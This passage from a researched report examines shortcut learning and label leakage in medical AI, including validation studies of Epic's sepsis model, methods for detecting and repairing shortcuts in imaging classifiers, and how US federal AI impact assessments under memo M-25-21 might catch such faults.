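The comparison model had no access to the orders, but its AUROC still fell by 0.09. As a rough estimate, earlier timing and sparser data could therefore account for three fifths of the Epic model's fall. Leakage probably explains some of the rest, although the two models also differed in other ways. When Kamran and colleagues compared patients with similar amounts of data, the Epic model still performed worse on predictions made before treatment than on those made before patients met the sepsis criteria. The gap narrowed as the amount of data increased.

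The method may have lowered both models' results. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of five hours into their stay, whereas the other patients stayed for a median of 86 hours. The usual test stopped counting scores at the onset of sepsis, so for patients without sepsis the highest score came from a much longer period, which gave more chances for a high score. This imbalance would also help explain how the Epic model's AUROC could fall significantly below 0.5, which a lack of information alone would not cause.

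A doctor's order is also an imperfect sign that the doctor has recognized sepsis. Valley told the University of Michigan that it can be hard to know which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care. A warning that arrives after the antibiotic order could still help with that decision. The study shows that version 1 gave Michigan's doctors almost no warning before they acted, but some of its later alerts may still have been useful.

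Alerts also came late in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The median warning time was zero minutes, and about half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after its onset. The study gives a sensitivity of 14.7% for sepsis within six hours of an alert, but that calculation leaves out 1,703 patients with sepsis whose alerts came at other times. The model gave a warning within the six hours before onset in only 10% of all 5,433 sepsis cases.

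### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic recommended in company documents that the model be trained on a hospital's own data before use. According to the documents, the new version also uses a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and relies less on antibiotic orders. The new model combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Dutta and colleagues list medications and procedures among its inputs, so it still receives some information about treatment.

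In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. They used the highest score from each encounter, excluding scores from after the onset of sepsis. In a second analysis, they used an earlier cut-off, excluding scores from after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. They calculated positive predictive values using the threshold at which the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

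| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before clinicians' first order | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 20.0% |

Moving the cut-off reduced the AUROC by no more than 0.03 at any site. This is good evidence that version 2 depends much less than version 1 on doctors' orders. Among the sepsis cases that version 2 caught, the median warning before doctors' first order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. Version 1 ran in the background at the same sites, where its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%.

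The exclusions make the new model look more sensitive than it would be in practice. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if a complete blood count, a routine blood test, is not yet available. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. If those patients count as missed, sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%, and at Emory to about 54%. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring how well the scores rank patients, but hospitals also need to know how many sepsis patients will get no usable warning.

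All four sites had tuned the model on their own past patients, so the results apply to those four versions, and another hospital would need to check its own. A single threshold would not suit every site, since the threshold for detecting 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory.

The label still depends partly on doctors' decisions. The study used Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that requires signs of organ damage and a suspected infection, which researchers infer from orders for a culture and antibiotics. If doctors never recognize and treat a patient's sepsis, the patient counts as not having it, and a correct warning counts as a false alarm. An alert can also add a case to the count by prompting a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated accuracy, because staff saw the alerts during the study. They consider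 a large effect unlikely, since sepsis rates did not change significantly and the hospitals had already been using alerts from version 1.

Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem with a silent trial at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital system. They trained version 2 on about 250,000 local encounters, then recorded its scores for 198,494 new encounters in 2024 without showing them to clinicians. The AUROC for these same encounters varied with the definition of sepsis. It was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under a definition based on SEP-1 and 0.85 under a definition for public health surveillance.

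They also repeated Kamran and colleagues' test. Under Sepsis-3, accuracy did not fall when they discarded scores generated after the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they discarded those generated after the first lactate order. They nevertheless state in their discussion that they found no significant loss of accuracy before clinical recognition.

The lactate result does not clearly show leakage. At the same cut-off, a measure that summarizes positive predictive value across thresholds rose from 0.24 to 0.38. A model that had only lost useful information should have done worse on both measures. The pattern may have arisen because this analysis included a larger share of patients who had a lactate test. Sepsis would be more common among them, and they would be harder to rank because most were already quite ill.

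### One score per stay or one per prediction

Most of these studies reduce a whole stay to its highest score, but staff receive alerts one at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of testing version 2 on the same 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The hospitals had not tuned the model, and it ran without showing alerts to staff.

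For the patient-level test, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else. For the prediction-level test, they started two hours after admission and repeated the following steps every hour:

1. They took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours.
2. They checked whether the patient developed sepsis in the next eight hours.
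3. They calculated the AUROC for all patients at that hour.

The researchers then averaged the hourly results. In another version, they muted the model for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do to avoid repeated warnings.

| Method | AUROC | Positive predictive value | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient level | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Prediction level | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |
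| Prediction level with muting | 0.53 | not given | not given |

The patient-level method leaves many false alarms uncounted. If a patient triggers an alert on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, the alert does not count as false because it is outside the eight-hour window. A patient without sepsis who triggers ten alerts counts as a single false positive.

Short visits also raised the model's AUROC. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, because many went home from the emergency department, so the model had little time to give them a high score. In Kamran and colleagues' study at Michigan, patients without sepsis stayed for days, so the same kind of test probably had the opposite bias. AUROCs based on each patient's highest score are therefore hard to compare between hospitals whose patients stay for different lengths of time.

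Other researchers found a smaller difference between the two methods. Wong, Currey and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 when they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours. Dutta and colleagues reported 0.84 with an eight-hour limit. Both teams had tuned the model locally, which may explain part of the difference from Tuttle and colleagues' 0.62. Tuttle and colleagues' figure was probably also lower because they compared patients who had been in hospital for the same length of time. Sepsis and high scores were both most common soon after arrival, so pooling scores from every hour can raise the AUROC simply because newly arrived patients tend to score higher.

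The three studies agree more closely about false alarms. In Wong, Currey and colleagues' test, only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold came in the four hours before sepsis. Staff who responded to every such score would have needed 24 to 69 patient evaluations to catch one case. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend muting repeated alerts, which would reduce the workload but not make each alert more accurate.

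Tuttle and colleagues' result suggests that muting has a drawback, because an early false alarm can suppress a later correct one. Their figure of 0.53 may exaggerate the harm, because if the first alert led staff to watch a patient more closely, they might notice the sepsis without a second alert.

### Why results differ between hospitals

The first version's accuracy also varied widely between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an analysis of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. It reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

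Version 2 followed a similar pattern. It did best at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis began in the emergency department, and worst at the two sites that were each a single large referral hospital. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Most of those patients were at low risk, so they were easy to rank below patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

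These differences may reflect the mix of patients rather than a shortcut. They also mean that a hospital could get a high AUROC by including many healthy emergency visitors in its test, even if the model worked much worse on the wards. A hospital that wants alerts for inpatients should therefore test the model on inpatients.

### Effects on patients

The best evidence that Epic's alerts help patients comes from a randomized trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* identifies the tool as Epic's. The trial appeared in early 2022, before version 2, so it must have tested version 1. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* gives the trial's results for 598 emergency patients with sepsis. The alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours,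 compared with 3.0 hours under standard care. Over 28 days, patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care.

The trial result seems to conflict with the finding that version 1 gave no useful early warning at Michigan. One reason may be that the model worked better at MetroHealth, where another study found an AUROC of 0.77 for version 1 in the emergency department. The trial also combined the alert with an automatic message to a pharmacist, which could have sped up antibiotic delivery even when a doctor already suspected sepsis. A tool can therefore help patients without giving doctors new information, although the trial cannot separate the effect of the score from the effect of the pharmacist. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

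Evidence on deaths is weaker. *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and colleagues, 2023) compared patients at one hospital before and after staff began to receive alerts. The odds of sepsis-related death were 44% lower afterwards, but the researchers called their study "hypothesis generating" because other changes over the same period could have contributed.

Dutta and colleagues also warn that alerts may lead staff to diagnose more mild cases. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 severe cases and 20 of those patients die. If it later also diagnoses 50 mild cases, and one of those patients dies, the death rate falls from 20% to 14% even though the hospital has not saved any more lives.

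There is more evidence for TREWS, a different sepsis system, but it is still non-randomized. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. After adjustment for differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours. However, clinicians may have responded faster to patients who differed in ways the adjustment did not capture.

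No study has yet shown that version 2 reduces deaths. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their study to measure outcomes, and the Massachusetts studies could not measure them because clinicians never saw the scores.

Many hospitals have not moved to the newer model. Epic told Dutta and colleagues that in May 2025, 125 health care organizations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2. It told Wong, Currey and colleagues that by August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

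## Tests of the methods meant to find shortcuts

In most of the cases above, researchers found a shortcut because they already suspected a particular cue, such as ink, a chest drain or an order for a blood culture. Other methods are meant to find shortcuts more systematically, or to remove them. To test such a method, researchers need models whose shortcuts they know, so they usually plant a cue in the training data and check whether the method detects it.

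### Saliency maps and other explanations

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested three kinds of explanation: saliency maps, concept activation and training point ranking. Concept activation measures how much a model's output depends on a user-defined feature. Training point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

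The team planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a model had learned a cue, the team added it to images the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as relying on the cue if more than 85% of those images switched to the class paired with that cue, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue.

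They then made three comparisons:

- **The auditor knows the cue.** On images that contained the cue, saliency maps and concept activation picked up the tag and the stripes, but they worked less well for the blur.
- **The auditor does not know the cue.** On ordinary images without the cue, none of the methods reliably distinguished a model that relied on a shortcut from a normal one.
- **The model does not use the cue.** Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the cue anyway, which would be a false alarm.

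The second comparison is a hard test because a saliency map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. An auditor who looked at tagged images might well notice the tag, as DeGrave and colleagues noticed the markers. But because of the false alarms, a highlighted tag is only a reason to test whether the model relies on it, for example by swapping the tag between images.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. No type of explanation helped participants detect a shortcut if they had not heard about possible shortcuts. Among those who had, only concept activation helped, and only when the shortcut was visible. Radiologists might do better with X-rays, since they know that a hospital tag has nothing to do with disease.

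*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and concludes, more favourably, that some explanations may be effective even for unknown shortcuts. Both studies compare explanations from models with and without a shortcut. An auditor usually has one model and no shortcut-free version to compare it with, so a measurable difference between the explanations may be of little practical use.

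### Saliency maps at a new hospital

Hospitals might also use saliency maps to flag individual patients whose X-rays the model may have misread, such as when the map highlights something outside the chest. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested this idea on two networks trained on the NIH's ChestX-ray14 collection. Each network made 303,768 decisions on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, with up to 12 possible findings per image.

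For each decision, they divided the share of the highlighting that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. A value of 1 means the highlighting was spread evenly. They compared this ratio with the model's confidence (the distance between its score and the threshold for flagging a finding). The table shows each measure's AUROC for separating correct flags from false alarms for one of the networks, a DenseNet-121.

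| Site | Highlighting on the chest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The researchers then built an error detector at the NIH from the model's confidence and whether it gave a similar answer for a mirror image. Adding the saliency measure did not help, and the results rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 at any site for either network. In Hanoi, the addition lowered the DenseNet's AUROC for detecting false alarms by 0.023. This happened because false alarms at the NIH had slightly more concentrated maps than correct flags of similar confidence, while the reverse was true in Hanoi.

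This is good evidence that a sensible-looking saliency map is not enough reason to trust a diagnosis. It is much weaker evidence about whether saliency maps can reveal shortcuts, because a chest drain is inside the chest and a network that relied on drains could score well on this measure. The study also summarised each map in only one way and did not ask radiologists to read the maps.

### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

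Researchers often check whether a network has picked up a patient's age or sex by using a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal representation of each image. *ShortKit-ML*, a framework that combines several detection methods, notes that probes can often recover sensitive attributes. But this is little evidence that the network relies on them. Achara and colleagues trained one X-ray network on data in which sex almost perfectly predicted the diagnosis, and another on balanced data. Probes recovered sex from both, with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.91, although the first network relied on it far more.

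Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, developed a more direct test:

1. They gave a diagnostic network a second task, predicting the patient's age.
2. They trained 125 copies with different weights on that task. A positive weight made a copy encode age more strongly, and a negative weight made it encode age less.
3. For each copy, they measured the error in predicting age from its internal representation, and how much its true and false positive rates varied with age.
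4. If copies that encoded age more strongly also performed less evenly across ages, they concluded that the model was using age as a shortcut.

They applied the test to pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, using NIH X-rays. They also made a biased dataset by removing some older patients without effusion and some younger patients with it. In a third, balanced dataset, age no longer predicted the diagnosis.

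| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | AUROC | Correlation between age error and unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Approximately none | 0.883 | 0.116 (not significant) |
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.224 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.668 |

A negative correlation means that copies with less information about age performed more evenly. The test therefore gave the clearest warning where the researchers had made the shortcut strongest. AUROC was highest for the biased data, so it would have given the opposite impression. Among copies that encoded age about equally well, performance differed by 47% per decade of age after training on the biased data and by 1.6% after training on the balanced data.

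The test can also rule out a suspected shortcut. In a skin disease model, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the model missed more acne in older patients. The correlation was not statistically significant (−0.177, p = 0.07), so Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was not the cause. However, they counted a similar correlation in the original effusion data (−0.224, p = 0.02) as a shortcut. With results this close to the significance threshold, a few more copies of the model could easily change the conclusion.

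To run this test, an auditor needs the training data, an age label for every patient and enough computing power to train the model many times. The method also defines a shortcut more narrowly, counting an attribute only if using it makes performance less even across patients without considerably improving overall accuracy.

### Estimating performance elsewhere from home data

External data are often hard to get. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (2024), Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues propose a method that needs no external data to estimate how well a model will generalize.

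Any such estimate depends on an assumption about the new hospital. In the earlier X-ray marker example, an estimate based on the marker becoming useless would be right for Hospital A but 40 points too low for Hospital B. Developers could still use it to see how far performance might drop, but a buyer would need local data to find out which of the two their hospital resembles.

### Locating the shortcut in the image

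Achara and colleagues' method, OSCAR, uses saliency maps to compare whole models instead of explaining single images. It requires three networks: the one under audit, one trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data, and one trained to predict the attribute suspected of being a shortcut. The auditor divides every map into regions, ranks the regions by importance and takes each region's median rank across the test set. OSCAR then measures how closely the audited network's ranking matches the attribute network's, controlling for the balanced network's ranking.

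In the X-ray experiment, the team chose 10,000 training images so that nearly all patients with pleural effusion were women and nearly all those without it were men, with only 50 images breaking the pattern. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the type of network and how the team divided the images. The correlation fell towards zero as the team added more images that broke the pattern. Tests with photographs of faces and brain scans also gave high correlations when the planted association was strong.

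These results are encouraging, but the auditor must already have named the attribute and collected labels for it. With those labels, the auditor can run a simpler test that needs only the model's outputs. The team used it first, confirming that shortcuts were present by checking accuracy separately for men and women with and without the disease. OSCAR also shows where in the image the shortcut is. That helped with faces, where reducing the influence of the implicated regions raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75%. The same repair did little for chest X-rays, perhaps because signs of sex are spread across the whole image. Worst-group accuracy rose from 26% to 30% in one network and fell from 35% to 33% in another.

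### Adding disease to normal X-rays

*RoentMod* presents a free image editor that adds a disease to a real X-ray from a short text prompt. It tests the editor by adding one finding at a time to normal X-rays and checking whether classifiers also raise their estimates for other findings.

A radiologist and a radiology resident first reviewed 800 edited images and judged 93% of them realistic. For the six findings the team kept, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of images. The team dropped two others, emphysema and lung nodules, because the tool added them less reliably.

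All four classifiers tested changed their estimates for one finding when the team added a different one. In ElixrB, a Google model, estimates for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs were especially sensitive, typically rising by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+, which was trained on six collections of X-rays, had the smallest shifts overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its estimates for every finding by 20 to 58 points.

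Faulty edits may explain part of this. An enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of images whose prompt had requested some other finding, and in 92% of those with added lung fluid, so a classifier that raised its estimate for an enlarged heart was often correct. This does not readily explain why adding lung fluid would raise the estimate for a hernia. But a large rise in percentile does not necessarily cause a false alarm, because a patient's estimate for a rare disease can be higher than most other patients' and still be far below the threshold.

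The tool can only add findings. To test whether a classifier relies on chest drains, for example, an auditor would need a different editor that can insert or erase a drain.

### What repair methods gained

*RoentMod* also used edited images to train a classifier. On NIH test images, this classifier had a higher AUROC for all six findings than one trained only on real NIH images, with gains from 0.03 for an enlarged heart to 0.19 for lung fluid. Gains were mostly smaller on PadChest, the Spanish collection. There, the AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.91 for hernias and from 0.67 to 0.69 for pneumonia, but fell from 0.86 to 0.85 for lung masses.

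Fewer shortcuts may not be the only reason for these gains. The image generator was trained on MIMIC-CXR, so the edited images gave the classifier indirect access to data from a second hospital. The new classifier also overcorrected somewhat, tending to underestimate one disease when another was present.

The simplest repair is rebalancing, in which developers show the network more copies of rare combinations, such as men with effusion in a dataset where most patients with effusion are women. Müller and Berens compared rebalancing with feature disentanglement, which divides a network's internal representation into one part for the disease and another for the suspected cue, then penalises any statistical dependence between them. A related approach, adversarial training, penalises the network if a second classifier can recover the cue.

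Müller and Berens trained networks to detect effusion on data in which the patient's sex matched the diagnosis 95% of the time. They tested the networks on an ordinary test set, on one with no link between sex and effusion, and on one where the training pattern was reversed for 95% of patients. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Training method | Ordinary | No link | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
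| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Rebalancing and disentanglement | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The last row shows the best combined method, which was barely better than rebalancing alone. Combining the two helped more with retinal scans, where the planted cue was a subtle image filter. The AUROC on the reversed test set was 0.74 after standard training, 0.90 with rebalancing and 0.98 with both.

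The standard network's results also show how easily an auditor could miss a shortcut. The network scored the same on the first two X-ray test sets, so an auditor who only broke the link between sex and effusion would have found nothing. The problem became obvious only in the reversed test. The study tested one known cue at a time and used no data from outside hospitals, so it does not show that the gains would carry over.

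Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) tested their repair on outside data in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*. They trained a "teacher" network on a small set of images without the planted cue, then trained a "student" on a much larger set that included the cue. They penalised the student when its predictions, including those from its intermediate layers, diverged from the teacher's.

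For chest X-rays, the task was to detect collapsed lungs. The planted cue was faint noise across the image, a small square in a fixed place, or a square whose position varied between images. It always matched the diagnosis in the student's training data. The table gives AUROCs on MIMIC-CXR images, which had no planted cues.

| Planted cue | Standard training | With a teacher | Standard training on data without the cue |
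|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.461 | 0.733 | 0.737 |
| Fixed square | 0.548 | 0.759 | 0.737 |
| Moving square | 0.688 | 0.763 | 0.737 |

The gain held at the second hospital. It also held for skin lesions, where models trained with a teacher had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.73 on a separate collection, compared with 0.56 to 0.65 for models trained without one.

However, the researchers knew which images were clean because they had planted the cues themselves, whereas a developer facing an unknown shortcut would not know. When the noise or the fixed square appeared in just 5% of the teacher's images of collapsed lungs, the student's performance declined noticeably. The "clean" X-rays were free only of the planted cues. Many images of collapsed lungs show chest drains, so the teacher may have passed that shortcut to the student, and it would probably have raised the student's score on the outside test.

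### Explanation or local validation

DeGrave and colleagues concluded that developers need both explainable AI and "principled external validation", because an outside test set can contain the same shortcuts as the training data. *AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology*, a review of cancer imaging, calls independent validation at several centres the "non-negotiable minimum standard". Chapagai and colleagues argue that hospitals should adjust thresholds using data from local patients and monitor the model using its confidence instead of saliency maps. They cite a randomized study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm from a biased model.

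Local validation found serious problems without saliency maps. When Chapagai and colleagues applied thresholds set at the NIH to Stanford's X-rays, the DenseNet's sensitivity for lung fluid fell from 42% to under 1%, although its AUROC there was still above 0.82. A hospital could detect this drop with a modest number of labelled images, and a new threshold would recover much of the lost sensitivity.

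According to the review, a model that relies on shortcuts can be expected to collapse at a hospital where the cues are missing, but some cues are present everywhere. Monitoring confidence does not solve this. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the DenseNet's flags helped, but 42% of those kept were still false alarms, down from 57% of all flags. Boland and colleagues found that networks trained with planted shortcuts were more confident than networks trained without them, so a monitor that accepts confident answers might accept the ones that rest on a shortcut.

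DeGrave and colleagues are right that ordinary external validation is not enough, but the evidence does not show that saliency maps solve the problem. Their strongest evidence came from the marker swap, and the maps were useful mainly for suggesting what to swap. Reviewing a model's mistakes can also suggest a cue to test, as it did with chest drains.

Once someone has named a cue, a hospital can use its own patients' data to test whether a model relies on it. For example, it can compare the model's scores for patients who have a collapsed lung but no chest drain with those for patients who have a drain but no collapsed lung, or exclude sepsis scores produced after treatment began. Such tests miss any cue that nobody has thought of, and none of the methods above has reliably found those cues.

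A hospital or agency that buys a finished product cannot use many of these methods. It often has only query access, meaning it can submit images and receive outputs but cannot inspect or retrain the model. The table assumes that the outputs are numerical scores and that the buyer has its own labelled images.

| Method | What it requires | Main result in tests | Possible with query access? |
|---|---|---|---|
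| Saliency maps | Usually the model's internals | Found visible cues that the auditor already suspected, with false alarms | Only types that hide parts of an image and watch the output, such as LIME, which took 1,000 altered copies per image |
| Concept activation | Model internals and a named concept | Helped people detect visible cues they had been told about | No |
| Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute | Training data, attribute labels and many retrained copies | Gave the strongest warning where researchers had strengthened the shortcut | No |
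| Estimating performance elsewhere from home data | Data from the original source | Depends on an assumption about the new site | Probably not, unless the developer shares its data |
| Comparing region rankings (OSCAR) | Model internals, attribute labels and two extra networks | Tracked the strength of planted shortcuts | No |
| Editing images | An editing tool that experts have checked | Revealed unwanted responses in all four classifiers tested | Yes |
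| Testing patients for whom the cue and the disease disagree | Labels for both the cue and the disease | Exposed a shortcut that a balanced test set had missed | Yes |
| Checking thresholds on local patients | Local disease labels | Revealed a near-total loss of sensitivity for one finding | Yes |
| Monitoring confidence | Scores and the threshold | Removed some false alarms, but may trust shortcuts | Yes |
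| Rebalancing, disentanglement or a teacher network | Training data and the ability to retrain | Greatly reduced reliance on known, planted cues | No |

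## What a US federal AI impact assessment would have caught

US federal agencies run hospitals, decide benefit claims and hire staff. Since April 2026, they have had to document safeguards for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The requirement comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The memorandum lists diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment of patients as high-impact uses unless an official documents why they do not meet the definition.

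### What agencies must test and document

Section 4(b) of M-25-21 sets out seven minimum practices for high-impact uses. The first is testing before deployment, which must reflect "expected real-world outcomes". An agency that cannot get the model, its code or its data must test another way, such as by querying the service and observing the outputs, or by sending evaluation data to the vendor and getting results back.

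An agency needs only query access to test whether a model relies on a suspected cue. Sending data to the vendor works less well if the vendor returns only an overall score, because the agency could not see how the model performed on cases where the cue or the disease is present without the other.

The second practice is the AI impact assessment, which must cover at least seven items:

- **A.** The purpose and expected benefit, compared with how the agency does the job now.
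- **B.** The quality of the data and the model's capability, including how the data were collected and whether they suit the purpose.
- **C.** Possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with plans to reduce any harm.
- **D.** A schedule for reassessment, including after significant modifications.
- **E.** Costs and expected savings.
- **F.** Comments from an independent reviewer, who works for the agency but did not help develop the AI.
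- **G.** The signature of the person accepting the risk.

The third practice is monitoring. Agencies must test and review the AI periodically, where feasible, and look for changes in the system, its data or the way people use it. The remaining practices cover staff training, human oversight, appeals and public feedback.

Section 4(b) names no metric and sets no minimum score, so an agency can base its whole assessment on accuracy. No item requires the agency to find out which inputs a model's output depends on. Item B comes closest, because an account of how developers collected their data can reveal a confounder. Elsewhere, M-25-21 encourages agencies to favour models that are "inherently more explainable, where possible". Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model was a weighted sum of its inputs, which is about as explainable as a predictive model can be, but someone would still have had to notice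 that the inputs included doctors' orders and ask what that meant for early warning.

Item D has a related gap. Experiments by D'Amour and colleagues suggest that retraining can give a model new shortcuts without changing its score. M-25-21 defines a significant modification partly by whether it makes earlier evaluations misleading, but an agency that tracks only accuracy would not detect this.

### Footnote 18

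M-25-21 mentions spurious correlations in footnote 18, which warns that using validation data for training could lead a model to "learn spurious correlations that make the model appear accurate in tests" but perform worse in real use. The footnote is attached to advice on buying AI, not to the mandatory practices in section 4(b). That advice encourages agencies, where practicable, to check that vendors have not trained on the test data.

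The footnote describes the symptom well, but training on validation data was not the main cause in the COVID-19, skin lesion or sepsis cases. Although some COVID-19 developers mixed training and test images, the shortcuts in all three cases would also have worked on new examples from the same source.

An agency that followed the procurement advice could therefore confirm that the test data were clean and become more confident in a misleading score.

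### A hypothetical assessment based on accuracy

Suppose a federal hospital system wants to use three models, all of which it treats as high-impact: a COVID-19 classifier built from merged collections, the skin lesion network whose false alarms more than tripled when moles had ink beside them, and version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which gave Michigan's doctors almost no warning before they acted. The case is hypothetical because all three predate M-25-21.

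In the first scenario, the agency accepts the developers' accuracy figures as its only evidence. For the COVID-19 classifier, it might receive a figure like the 98% accuracy one early group reported. For the skin lesion network, it would receive an AUROC of about 0.97 on unmarked lesions, and for the sepsis model, Epic's figures of 0.76 to 0.83. Staff could use these numbers to support the expected benefit under item A and the model's capability under item B. The independent reviewer could confirm that the developers had kept the test examples out of training. The responsible official would find no reason in the file to refuse to sign.

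Monitoring accuracy after deployment would help with the COVID-19 classifier, because laboratory tests would soon show how often it was wrong. But it could make the sepsis model appear to have improved in use. If staff included every score up to discharge, they might get an AUROC like Michigan's 0.87, which is higher than any Epic had reported, even though many of the model's high scores came after treatment had begun.

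The source of an accuracy figure therefore matters. If the hospital system had tested the sepsis model on its own patients, counting only scores from before the onset of sepsis, it might have found an AUROC near Michigan's 0.63. That would have been a good reason to reject the model or investigate further, even if the hospital system knew of no shortcut.

### The same models on the fullest reading

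The table shows which practice or item could have caught each fault if the hospital system had read every requirement as broadly as the wording allows.

| Model and fault | Practice or item | When | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19: recognises the source of an image | Data quality (B) | Before any testing | Separate lists of sources for images with and without COVID-19 |
| COVID-19: recognises the source of an image | Pre-deployment testing | Before deployment | X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19 from the same hospitals and months |
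| COVID-19: uses projection or positioning, which may also work at other hospitals | Pre-deployment testing | Before deployment | Front-to-back X-rays of very ill patients without COVID-19, and standard views of patients with it |
| Skin lesions: ink raises the score | Pre-deployment testing | Before deployment | The same moles photographed with and without ink |
| Skin lesions: ink raises the score | Monitoring | Probably months after deployment | Confirmed diagnoses and a record of which moles had ink |
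| Sepsis: reacts to doctors' suspicion | Data quality (B) | Before any testing | A full list of inputs and the rule for setting the time of onset |
| Sepsis: reacts to doctors' suspicion | Expected benefit (A) | During a silent trial | The times of alerts and of doctors' first orders |
| Sepsis: reacts to doctors' suspicion | Monitoring | After enough sepsis cases | The same times, from routine records |

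The COVID-19 fault was the easiest to catch. A reviewer could have found it without running the model, by reading that all the positive images came from one set of sources and all the negative ones from another. A small local test would then have been enough to challenge the developers' claims. With 50 infected and 50 uninfected patients, an AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.85, which excludes near-perfect performance. Cues such as projection are harder to catch, because a classifier that relied on them could do fairly well in that test.

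Item A is probably the most useful for the sepsis model, because it requires a comparison with what the agency already does. At Michigan, counting every correctly flagged patient as someone the alerts could help would have overstated the potential benefit more than fourfold, because most of these patients received antibiotics promptly anyway. The hospital system could make this comparison from its own records, without access to the model's code.

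M-25-21 also requires assessments to use "target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes". A strict reviewer could therefore have objected to Epic's label, which depended on when clinicians intervened. Proposing a better label would have been harder, since newer definitions of sepsis also depend partly on doctors' orders.

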